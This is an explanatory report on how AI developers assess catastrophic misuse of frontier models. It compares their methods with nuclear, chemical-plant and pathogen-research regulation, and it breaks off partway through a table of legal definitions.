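# Assessing catastrophic misuse scenarios for frontier AI models, and what the results should oblige developers to do

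## What a threat-scenario assessment is and what it decides

A threat-scenario assessment is a structured study of how people could use a powerful AI model to cause mass harm. The assessor writes down who might attack, what they would want and which steps they would have to complete. Tests then show how much the model would help with those steps, and whether the safeguards meant to prevent that help would work. Somebody then has to decide whether to continue training the model, let the company's own staff use it, release it, restrict it or withdraw it.

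Part of this work is also called threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to start. Analysts can pick a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial market crash, and ask how a model might help cause it. Or they can start with what the model can do and work forward to how someone might misuse it. The Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, favours combining the two.

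An assessment needs more than a list of scenarios. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) pair scenario building with risk estimation, which means assigning a likelihood and a severity to each path to harm. They add that most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative, which makes it hard to say which of two alarming scenarios deserves attention first.

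AI developers (the companies that train the most capable models and decide who may use them) mostly write their own threat scenarios and run their own tests, with help from commissioned experts and academics. In nuclear security, by contrast, a regulator describes the attacker that a site must be able to defeat, known as the design-basis threat. Governments play a smaller part in AI assessments. Semafor reports that President Trump signed an executive order asking technology firms to voluntarily submit frontier models for safety inspection.

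### The decisions that hang on it

The earliest decision concerns training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes the relevant wording from many companies. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

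Internal use is easy to overlook because nothing has been published and no customer is involved, but hundreds of employees may already have access to a capable model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of seven experts grade AI companies, recommends that OpenAI evaluate these risks before broad internal use "rather than after".

Developers can release a model to different degrees. Meta's policy distinguishes a closed deployment from a limited release and from publication of the model itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, some models in the first half of 2026 crossed thresholds that their own makers considered too consequential for release without firm restrictions. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor,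 Fable 5, to the public in June. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension under an export-control directive, citing national security. A model can therefore also be withdrawn after release, and in this case the government made that decision instead of the developer.

A developer can also run an assessment without tying any decision to its result. The same index criticises xAI for having no procedure that connects a breached threshold to a deployment decision. Without such a procedure, even good tests leave open what a company will do about a danger it has measured.

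### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, though laws and company policies set different thresholds. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of a model by a person or group to cause harm. The term excludes accidents and models that act on their own.

A *threat scenario* is a written account of an actor, a goal, a route to harm and the part a model plays in it. In one scenario from Meta's policy, "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" become able to carry out complex chemical and biological work. This specifies an actor and a milestone, but assessors need much more detail about the group's resources and where it would get stuck without help before they can test a model against the scenario.

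The other terms are easiest to see in an example, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a small group attempting some attack has a 1 per cent chance of success with search engines, textbooks and whatever else it can get hold of. That is the *baseline*: what the same actor could do without the model under assessment. With free use of the new model its chance rises to 3 per cent. The *uplift*, the increase that the model adds to the baseline, is 2 percentage points. (Uplift can also mean an increase in the harm done, if the model makes an attack worse without making it likelier to succeed.)

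The developer now adds *safeguards*, the measures that stop misuse: refusals, filters, account checks, monitoring, and protection of the model against theft. If these deny the group the model's help nine times in ten, the group's chance of success is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 per cent. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is the *residual risk*, and the model accounts for 0.2 percentage points of it.

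The value of those safeguards depends on *exposure*, meaning who can reach the model, in what form, how often and for how long. The extreme case is an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A user can remove the refusals from a downloaded copy, and the developer cannot monitor or recall it. In the example, the group's chance returns to about 3 per cent and stays there.

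The choice of baseline can change how much risk a model appears to add. If a rival has already published an open-weight model that takes the group to 2.5 per cent, the new model adds only half a point to a baseline that includes the rival's. Yet the group is just as dangerous with the new model as it would be if the rival's did not exist. Developers use different baselines. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats compares the model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for risk before safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 description of its policy. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta compare with what is available now, and Microsoft and Meta expressly include other AI models.

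The Forum warns that a moving baseline invites "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk, none crosses a line, and the total grows. It also warns that a fixed baseline may hold back a careful developer while less careful ones proceed, and that it ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. The two baselines probably measure different things. The fixed one shows how much the danger to the public has grown, and the moving one shows how much withholding this particular model would achieve. A finding of low uplift therefore means very little unless the assessment states which baseline it used.

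### The steps in order

The assessment has eight steps, and a mistake in one affects those that follow. If the scenarios include only amateurs, the model will be tested only with amateurs, and nobody will learn how much it helps a trained chemist.

| Step | What the assessor has to settle |
|---|---|
| 1. Harms | Which kinds of harm are grave enough to assess, including any casualty or damage figure fixed by law |
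| 2. Scenarios | Who would attempt them, by what route, and where a model could help |
| 3. Harm estimate | How many people an attack could hurt, what it could destroy, and how likely it is |
| 4. Model tests | How much uplift the model gives over a stated baseline |
| 5. Safeguard tests | Whether a determined attacker can get round the protections |
| 6. Review | Whether someone other than the developer's own team finds the work sound |
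| 7. Duties | What the developer must now do, or refrain from doing |
| 8. Revision | Which events make the result out of date |

### Three questions that need separate answers

Whether a model "is dangerous" or "poses acceptable risk" depends on at least three questions: what the model can do, how likely someone is to use it for harm, and how much risk is acceptable. People often talk as though a single test had answered all three.

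Steps 4 and 5 mainly concern what the model can do, with and without its protections. Testers can give it tasks and compare people who have access to it with people who don't. More and better testing reduces any uncertainty in the results.

Likelihood of use must also be judged on evidence, but that evidence is scarcer. It depends on how many people want to cause mass harm, how competent they are and whether they would choose this route. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, cites a medical journal's finding that biological agents account for 0.02 per cent of all historical terrorist attacks. This is somewhat reassuring, but such attacks may have been rare either because few people wanted to make them or because few people could. If few could, a model that supplies the missing skill would make the historical rate a poor guide.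 The Frontier Model Forum concedes that numerical estimates of frontier AI risk, where they exist, often rest on expert consultation rather than historical data.

If ten groups like the invented one each made an attempt over a decade, one would expect 0.1 successful attacks without the model, 0.3 with the unprotected model and 0.12 with the protected one. Evidence could in principle correct every one of those figures, but it could not show whether the model's benefits in medicine, research and ordinary work justify the extra 0.02 expected attacks with the protected model. Somebody has to choose, and people who agree on all the figures can still choose differently. The Forum, though made up of developers, holds that the choice goes beyond technical considerations and requires public discussion and suitable governance.

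Company policies tend to blur capability, likelihood and judgements about what matters. Google DeepMind's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as METR quotes it, refers to uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". Uplift is about capability, expected harm also depends on likelihood, and "severe" is a judgement about what matters. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and "sufficiently" involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

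There is a fair argument for letting capability stand in for the rest. Nobody can measure the intentions of strangers, and a rule of the form "if the model can do this, then protect it in that way" at least gives a developer something to act on before any attack has happened. The drawback is that two models with the same abilities get the same label even if one sits behind account checks and the other is free to download. Frontier companies partly make up for this with a second threshold, which they apply after safeguards to decide whether the remaining risk permits release. They choose how much risk is acceptable at this second threshold, usually in a few qualitative words.

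Evidence and choice aren't entirely separate. When experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten, choosing between the middle estimate and the worst plausible one is a decision about how cautious to be. But an assessor can state which estimate they used and who chose it, so readers can disagree with the choice without redoing the tests.

### Which companies have committed themselves

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a policy for assessing and managing severe risks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also found that the number had more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. It seems to have stayed the same since then, as *Silent Revision* (Zhu,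 2026), a study of how these documents change, still covered twelve developers in September 2026.

METR also recorded what the twelve policies have in common.

| Element of the policy | Companies, of twelve |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Some form of accountability or oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's parameters against theft | 11 |
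| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Stated timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to draw out the model's full capabilities | 7 |

The bottom row is important because a developer whose tests underestimate its model can conclude in good faith that it has little to guard against. Every company promises safeguards, but five make no commitment to test in a way that avoids such underestimates. The table shows only that a commitment exists, not whether it is precise or whether the company keeps it.

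Some of these figures are probably out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists versions up to 3.4. METR had counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development, but the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that all four had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Zhu found that three quarters of the changes traced between successive versions weakened or removed a commitment. A language model did the first round of that coding and no second human independently checked it, so the exact share warrants some caution, but the overall trend matches the Institute's finding.

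METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies that signed up at Seoul or afterwards but had published no safety policy by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered AI that runs on devices. The Future of Life Institute adds DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had published no framework by mid-2026.

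The European Union and California have given such documents legal force but have not settled how to do the work behind them. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what qualifies.

### The joint call of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the heads of three rival developers, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed an open letter to US legislators about biological weapons. In the letter, reproduced in full in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories ask for a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, to check orders and customers and keep records. Several such companies also signed, as did biologists and former security officials.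 The signatories do not ask for any new duties on AI developers, although Semafor summarized the letter as a call for laws to prevent the use of AI to create biological weapons.

The paper separates the three questions better than most company policies do. It is definite about capability, stating that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. It calls the evidence on what this means for the threat today "genuinely mixed", but warns that the knowledge barriers that have held attackers back may well erode. It defends screening as a measure that makes sense on any view of AI, because screening is well understood and disrupts little.

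Causing harm usually involves steps that the developer doesn't control, and how well others guard those steps affects how much a model's help is worth to an attacker. An assessor can therefore count DNA screening as a working barrier only if the attacker in the scenario would actually encounter it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, dated 12 November 2026, describes a White House policy issued a week earlier that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers who screen. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Many suppliers already screen voluntarily, but no federal rule yet requires them to screen orders from privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and two bills that could close the gap were still before Congress.

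## How nuclear, chemical and pathogen regulators set their scenarios

US authorities overseeing nuclear power, chemical plants and pathogen research either choose the threat scenarios themselves or set rules for choosing them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, sets the design-basis threat, which describes the attacker each plant must be able to defeat. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires chemical plants to assume that their largest tank empties and to estimate how far the harm would spread. Agencies that fund research on dangerous pathogens ask, before an experiment begins, what it could produce and what others could learn from it.

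### From intelligence reports to mock attacks

The NRC issued its first design-basis threat in 1977. It requires the company that holds the operating licence to defend against that threat "with high assurance".

Revisions start with intelligence. NRC staff follow terrorist tactics with help from the FBI, CIA, Department of Homeland Security and other agencies. According to the NRC's web page *Threat Assessment*, the staff report on the threat to the commissioners every year. If they learn something that casts serious doubt on the assumed attacker, they notify the commissioners immediately.

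When the threat seems to have changed, the NRC's staff propose a new description of it. *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC notice that announced a major revision of the rule, explains how they set the number of attackers after 2001. They compared hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years, without excluding the rare, very large ones, and studied attacks on protected sites and terrorists' training manuals. These data needed interpreting. For example, the attacks of 11 September 2001 can be counted as one attack by nineteen people or as four attacks by about five each. The government's official terrorism report described four separate but coordinated hijackings, while the FBI counted one act by four teams. Some members of the public wanted plants to prepare for nineteen attackers.

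Law enforcement and intelligence agencies then comment on the proposed tactics. Before it strengthened the assumed threat in 2003, the NRC also took comments from state and local agencies and from the nuclear industry. For the 2007 rule it invited the public as well and received 919 comments. The commissioners decide, and they don't always follow their staff's advice. In January 2009 a staff proposal to give the assumed attacker more capabilities failed on a 2–2 vote, according to news reports cited in *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service report.

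The resulting threat has a public part and a secret part. The public rule, section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1), names the kinds of attack. Restricted documents specify details such as the weapons and ammunition. The NRC can update those documents without changing the rule, as long as the new details fit within its wording. The NRC can therefore respond quickly to new intelligence, but outsiders cannot tell how strong an attacker the plants have prepared for.

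Each licensee then writes plans for its own site, covering physical security, the response to an attack and the training of guards. The NRC reviews and approves the plans.

The last step is a mock attack. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 requires the NRC to conduct these "force-on-force" exercises at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. A team posing as attackers tries to enter the most closely guarded part of the plant and pretends to disable a "target set", a group of components that the plant needs to stay safe. The Congressional Research Service reports that the NRC carried out 23 such inspections in 2012 and found deficiencies in 11 of them, most of low significance. In one exercise, the mock attackers managed to destroy or damage a complete target set. The NRC had approved that plant's security plan, so its paper review had not been enough to find the weakness.

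### The attacker in the public rule

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, as it stood in July 2026, gives the attacking force these attributes:

- **Tactics.** Violent assault, stealth or deception, by one group, several groups, individuals or a mixture, through one entry point or several.
- **People.** Well-trained and dedicated attackers, with military skills, who are willing to kill or die and know enough to find the equipment or locations that matter.
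- **Inside help.** Knowledgeable insiders who pass on information, take an active part, or both.
- **Weapons and equipment.** Suitable weapons, including hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and accurate long range, plus incapacitating agents and explosives that attackers can carry.
- **Transport.** Land and water vehicles to bring people and equipment close to their target.

The rule adds an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle, a bomb in a boat and a cyberattack. Either bomb may accompany an assault from outside. Some types of licensee are exempt from particular threats, such as the boat bomb.

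This attacker appears twice, with slightly different wording, because there are two threats. *Radiological sabotage* is a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public through exposure to radiation, and it applies generally to power reactors and certain fuel facilities. *Theft or diversion* concerns material usable in a nuclear weapon, and it applies only to the fuel facilities, which hold such material in quantity. The two threats call for different defences because a saboteur succeeds on reaching the right equipment, while guards get a second chance to stop a thief, who has to leave with the material.

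The rule gives no numerical probability for "high assurance". In 2016 the commissioners decided that the term was functionally equivalent to "reasonable assurance", the usual standard in reactor safety, and that nobody should apply security rules with a "zero risk" mentality.

### Where the operator's duty stops

In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted a rule reflecting the principle that private guards cannot be asked to fight an army. The rule, 10 CFR 50.13, exempts operators from designing against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person", or against the effects of weapons used in US defence.

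The rule came out of a case about possible missile attacks on nuclear facilities near Cuba. A federal appeals court upheld it in 1968, in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The Commission had argued that no practicable reactor design could withstand the full range of modern weapons, and that the whole nation shares the risk of enemy attack and relies on its armed forces and internal security to meet it.

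In 1994, the nuclear industry argued that the phrase "or other person" covers any terrorist. The NRC was then adding vehicle bombs to the design-basis threat, after an intrusion at a nuclear plant and the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. It rejected the argument, answering that a company can build a vehicle barrier but not a missile defence. It rejected the argument again in 2007, on the ground that the threat concerns what attackers can do, not their nationality or sponsor.

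The line therefore depends on what the defender can manage, not on the most dangerous attack that the intelligence services think credible. The 2003 orders described the "largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should have to face. In 2007 the NRC wrote of "adversary characteristics against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend". The most dangerous credible attack may fall outside the operator's duty, in which case the police, the armed forces or airport security have to stop it. The NRC denies that the threat is a "worst case", because there is no limit to the attacks that people can imagine.

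Operators have some duties even for attacks outside the design-basis threat. They don't have to stop an aircraft attack, for example, but since 2002 the NRC has required every plant to prepare for the large fires and explosions that a crash could cause. It also requires new reactors to have design features that would keep the core cool or the containment intact after a large airliner hit them.

The nuclear example is useful mainly because its division of duties is written down. An AI developer could divide its duties in a similar way. It might have to withstand criminals who try to get around its safeguards, but rely on the state for help against a foreign intelligence service. It might still have to limit the damage if that service stole the model.

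### The dispute over attacks from the air

The 2001 attacks led fairly quickly to secret orders, but a public rule took more than five years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | Hijackers attack New York and Washington |
| February 2002 | The NRC orders plants to prepare for large fires and explosions, including those from an aircraft crash |
| April 2003 | New orders strengthen the design-basis threat |
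| July 2004 | The Committee to Bridge the Gap, a campaign group, petitions for a stronger threat and for shields against aircraft |
| August 2005 | Congress requires a new rule and lists twelve factors to consider |
| November 2005 | The NRC publishes its proposal |
| March 2007 | It publishes the final rule, which takes effect in April |
| July 2009 | A federal appeals court upholds the rule |

The 2003 orders required more guards, patrols and barriers, vehicle checks further from the plant, and stricter employee screening. The NRC made them binding without the public procedure that normally precedes a rule. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a Californian nuclear safety group, sued over this. According to Public Citizen, the case became moot once the NRC agreed to make a rule through the normal procedure.

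In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress then told the NRC to consider the events of 2001; physical, cyber, biochemical and other threats; large coordinated teams; help from several employees; suicide attacks; threats by water and air; large explosives and modern weapons; attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant; long-lasting fires; attacks on shipments of spent fuel; emergency planning; and theft of nuclear material. The final rule expressly covers multiple groups, suicide attacks, insiders, boats and cyberattacks. The NRC left out fires because a fire results from an attack and is not a characteristic of the attacker. It left out aircraft because active defence against them would need military weapons, such as ground-based missiles, and deploying those was for other departments to decide.

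Meanwhile, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had examined how the NRC arrived at the 2003 threat. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), it found the process generally logical and well defined, but criticised how the industry's views had entered it. The threat assessment staff sent their draft to the industry and others, and changed some of their recommendations after the industry objected to certain weapons. The GAO said this made the changes appear to be based on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, rather than on the threat itself. It also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force could reasonably face. It recommended that the NRC write down such criteria and have different people assess the threat and collect the industry's reactions.

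This criticism is convincing even if every change was sensible. Plant operators know things about defending a plant that intelligence analysts don't. But whether an attack is likely and whether a company can afford to repel it are separate questions. If the same staff settle both in one draft, nobody can later tell whether they removed a weapon because terrorists were unlikely to have it or because guards would probably fail to stop it. The problem is worse when an AI company writes its own scenarios, because the staff who assess the threat also bear the consequences of what they conclude.

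Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace, joined by New York State, went back to court over the 2007 rule. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), two of the three Ninth Circuit judges rejected their challenge to the exclusion of air attacks. The petitioners argued that the "reasonable expectation" test was new, but the majority thought the NRC had long applied it in substance, since every threat it had added was one that guards could fight. On this view, an aeroplane is more like a missile than a truck, because attackers don't use it to get into the plant and the guards have nobody to fight after the impact.

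The petitioners also argued that the NRC had failed in its legal duty to provide "adequate protection" by leaving out air attacks. The majority answered that adequate protection allows some risk, and that the NRC could rely on other federal agencies to prevent most attacks and on measures at the plants to limit the damage from the rest. It quoted another court's earlier ruling that a regulator does not ignore a risk by leaving it to other public bodies. On the twelve factors, the majority held that Congress had required the NRC to consider air threats, which it had done, but not to include them in the rule.

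Judge Sidney Thomas disagreed about the evidence. He accepted the division of duties between private guards and the state, and that the NRC could keep its security information secret. But the NRC relied on site studies that it claimed showed a low likelihood of damage to the core and a release of radioactivity. Thomas pointed out that every study in the record, including some the NRC had commissioned, found that some plants might not withstand an airliner crash.

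The majority asked only whether the NRC's decision was arbitrary, a test that gives an agency wide discretion. It did not find that the plants were safe from aircraft. Thomas's objection seems harder to answer, since a regulator that leaves a threat for someone else to handle still needs good evidence that the remaining danger is small. When that evidence is secret, the public has to trust the regulator about the size of the danger, which is the point in dispute.

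### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its security rules to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks". Part 73, the set of rules containing the design-basis threat, has so far changed less than the announcements might suggest.

The list of adversary attributes was still in force in July 2026 and included everything the NRC had added in 2007. In March 2026, the NRC made final a new licensing framework for advanced reactors that lets applicants choose between the older physical security rule and a more flexible one. Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reports that in February the NRC, citing the change in priorities under the executive order, dropped three proposed rules meant to strengthen security for spent fuel and for a deep underground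 repository.

The most definite change is to the mock attacks. On 3 April 2026 the commissioners voted to phase out NRC-led exercises by 2028, after which licensees will lead them and the NRC will observe. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the staff had recommended two exercises per inspection and a larger role for licensees in writing the scenario, but the commissioners chose a single exercise conducted by the licensee. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says the new security inspections require about half the resources previously needed and describes them as more focused on what matters most. The 2005 Act requires the NRC to conduct force-on-force exercises, so the new arrangement seems to depend on whether observing an exercise counts as conducting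 it.

A wider revision followed in June, in the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), which is a proposal and not a final rule.

| Subject | Existing rule | June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of protection | High assurance | Reasonable assurance |
| Armed responders | At least ten | A number that the licensee works out for its site |
| Who responds | Armed staff at the plant | Police or other offsite forces may do part of the job, or all of it with the Commission's prior approval |
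| Tactical drills | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |
| Review of the security programme | Every 24 months | At intervals that depend on risk |

Plants would still run at least one full mock attack of their own each year. The proposal also introduces "achievable target sets", meaning equipment that the assumed attacker could destroy and whose loss would irreversibly lead to a release above set radiation doses. A licensee would be exempt from most of the physical security rule if it could show that it had no such sets, without counting on guards or operators to intervene. Some spent fuel stores separate from an operating reactor could switch to lighter rules and would no longer have to defend against the design-basis threat.

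The NRC argues that modern sensors make some of the old requirements pointless, that guard forces have mature training programmes, and that licensees should be free to choose how they meet a goal. It estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects, in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, that the agency is returning to the habits that left plants exposed before the September 11 attacks. Replacing "high" with "reasonable" assurance probably matters least, given the 2016 decision. Holding fewer drills and letting plants lead their own mock attacks matter more, because both reduce the independent evidence that a plant can defeat the attacker in the regulator's scenario.

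The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) gave 23 November 2026 as the planned date for the final rule. The proposal came out four months behind that schedule, and in July the NRC extended the comment period. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency called a different rule, which lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor projects, its first major change to reactor regulations since the order. This suggests that the security proposal was still pending when the NRC finalised that rule.

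### Design-basis accidents and Fukushima

Nuclear engineers applied the idea of a design basis to accidents before the NRC applied it to attackers. A *design-basis accident* is a failure that the designer must assume will happen, such as the sudden break of the largest pipe carrying cooling water. The designer must also assume that a safety component fails at the same time, and show that the reactor would still stay within set limits.

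Attackers may study a nuclear plant and strike where its defences are weakest. If the plant adds a second fence, they may go to the gate instead. Equipment failures don't adapt in this way. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from records of similar pumps, and adding a second pump doesn't make the first more likely to fail. The nuclear threat rule therefore describes people and their capabilities, and leaves the mock attackers to find a route. An assessor of AI misuse who tests a model against a fixed list of questions largely ignores attackers' ability to adapt.

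The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 exposed a weakness in both uses of the idea. The operator had assessed the plant for a tsunami of about 5.7 metres, but the wave was roughly 14 metres high. It flooded emergency generators and electrical equipment, disabling the plant's several backup systems together, and three reactor cores melted. The Congressional Research Service notes that the disaster showed a containment building cannot completely block a radioactive release when cooling fails for several hours or longer.

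A design basis is someone's choice of how severe an event to prepare for, and worse events can still happen. Fukushima was designed for too small a tsunami and had too little protection against a larger one. Assuming a larger wave would have helped, but an even larger one would still have been possible. In 2012 the NRC therefore ordered US plants to keep portable equipment and plans for restoring cooling after an extreme event, whatever its cause, and in 2019 it made such requirements permanent. These duties resemble the ones for aircraft crashes. Their main advantage is that they don't depend on anyone having foreseen the right event.

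### The EPA's worst case

The EPA avoids most of the argument about likelihood by prescribing the scenario. Under its Risk Management Program, a plant that holds more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances must estimate how far the effects of a *worst-case release*, defined in 40 CFR 68.25, could reach. For a toxic gas, the plant normally takes the largest quantity in any single vessel or pipe and assumes that all of it escapes in ten minutes. The standard weather is a wind of 1.5 metres per second in very stable air, so the gas disperses poorly. The plant may count on a wall or an enclosure that works without power or people, but not on an alarm, a pump or an operator who closes a valve.

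Suppose a plant has four tanks of a toxic gas and the largest holds 10 tonnes. The worst-case release is 10 tonnes in ten minutes, or 1 tonne a minute. The other three tanks don't count, even if a fire would probably reach them too. If written procedures limit the largest tank to 6 tonnes, and no other tank holds more than that, the figure falls to 0.6 tonnes a minute. The plant doesn't have to identify a cause, because the calculation is the same for corrosion, an earthquake or a bomb.

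Since such an event may be extremely unlikely, 40 CFR 68.28 also requires *alternative release scenarios*. These must be more likely than the worst case and must normally still reach people outside the fence. The plant can assume typical weather and working safety equipment, and must consider its own accident history. In the example, a hose might come loose and leak 50 kilograms a minute until an automatic valve closes after four minutes. That would release 200 kilograms, a fiftieth of the worst case.

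The worst-case scenario shows planners how large an area might be in danger, and the alternative scenario gives the fire service something more probable to train for. Under the prescribed assumptions, two plants that hold the same quantity of the same gas should get similar worst-case distances, so neither gains by being optimistic. But the result cannot show which plant is more likely to have an accident, because a careless plant can report the same distance as a careful one.

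This method depends on knowing how much of the substance there is and where it is. AI models have no such inventory, which limits how far the method applies to them.

### Research whose results are the hazard

Pathogen research is closer to the AI case because the hazard is partly knowledge. Even if a laboratory keeps a virus locked up, it cannot control who uses a method it has published. US policy uses the term *dual-use research of concern* for life-science work that others could directly misapply to threaten public health or security.

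The best-known dispute began in 2011, when two research groups wanted to publish work that had made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. A federal advisory board first recommended withholding the details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing new information, it recommended publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Both appeared that year. By the time the board met, the experiments were over and many people knew the results, so the board could only consider how far the knowledge should spread.

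Later policies moved the review to an earlier stage. Under a federal policy of May 2024, researchers check whether a proposed project involves certain agents and whether they can reasonably anticipate certain results, such as making a pathogen more harmful. A committee at their institution reviews that judgement. If the project qualifies, the institution and the funding agency weigh its risks and benefits and agree on a plan to reduce the risks, which may cover how the researchers communicate their results. Work that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential also needs review by the federal department.

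US policy now rests on Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed on 5 May 2025, one day before the 2024 policy took effect. The order required agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China and Iran, and in countries without adequate oversight. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and the order covers work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more dangerous and could have significant consequences for society. It suspended other federally funded research of this kind at least until a new policy was ready, and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Laboratories that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The science office missed the September 2025 deadline, so before starting such work a laboratory has to check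 the order and its funder's current terms as well as the 2024 procedure.

These controls work mainly through federal funding. For privately funded research, the order called only for a strategy, which leaves a gap much like the one in DNA screening.

Review before the work begins has its own weakness because it relies on foresight. Researchers must say what they can "reasonably anticipate", but experiments are worth doing partly because nobody knows the answer. AI developers face a similar problem when they decide whether to train a larger model, although they can test the model before releasing it. The bird flu researchers could likewise have withheld their results, but nobody can recall published knowledge or a downloaded model.

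### What the rules fix and what they leave open

| Method | Fixed by rule | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear design-basis threat | The attacker's general skills, inside help, equipment and modes of attack | The number of attackers and exact weapons, which the NRC decides in secret; what private guards can reasonably face; how each site defends itself |
| Design-basis accident | The failures to assume and the limits that the plant must stay within | Which failures and natural events are credible, and how severe they could be |
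| EPA worst case | The quantity, the release time and the standard weather | The choice of dispersion model and the credit for passive barriers |
| EPA alternative scenario | That it be more likely than the worst case and normally reach beyond the fence | Which accident to assume, and which safety equipment would work |
| Pathogen research review | The kinds of agent and result that trigger a review | What researchers can foresee, and whether the benefits justify the risk |

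The EPA's worst case leaves the company the least discretion, but only because officials made the hard choices in advance, such as assuming a ten-minute release from one tank instead of four. These choices are public, so a critic can rerun the calculation with two tanks. The public can't check the assumed nuclear threat in this way, because a full description of the attacker would show real attackers what they need. The same problem applies to AI misuse. Part of such an assessment will have to stay secret, and an independent assessor with access to that part will have to check it on the public's behalf.

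## Choosing the harms and writing the scenarios

AI developers choose the harms and write the scenarios themselves. No regulator specifies an attacker or a worst case for them to start from, though a few laws and bills define how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's creation, storage, use or release of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model doing one of several listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

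The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, copies this definition almost word for word. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, changes it in a few places. It is still a bill, and its definition could change again. One of its two sponsors outlined a revised version on 19 November without releasing the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an earlier federal draft also stayed close to the state laws.

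Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes Anthropic's own proposal as an early, private draft. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on the same scale.

| Text | Risk must be | Weapons covered | Cyberattacks covered |
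|---|---|---|---|
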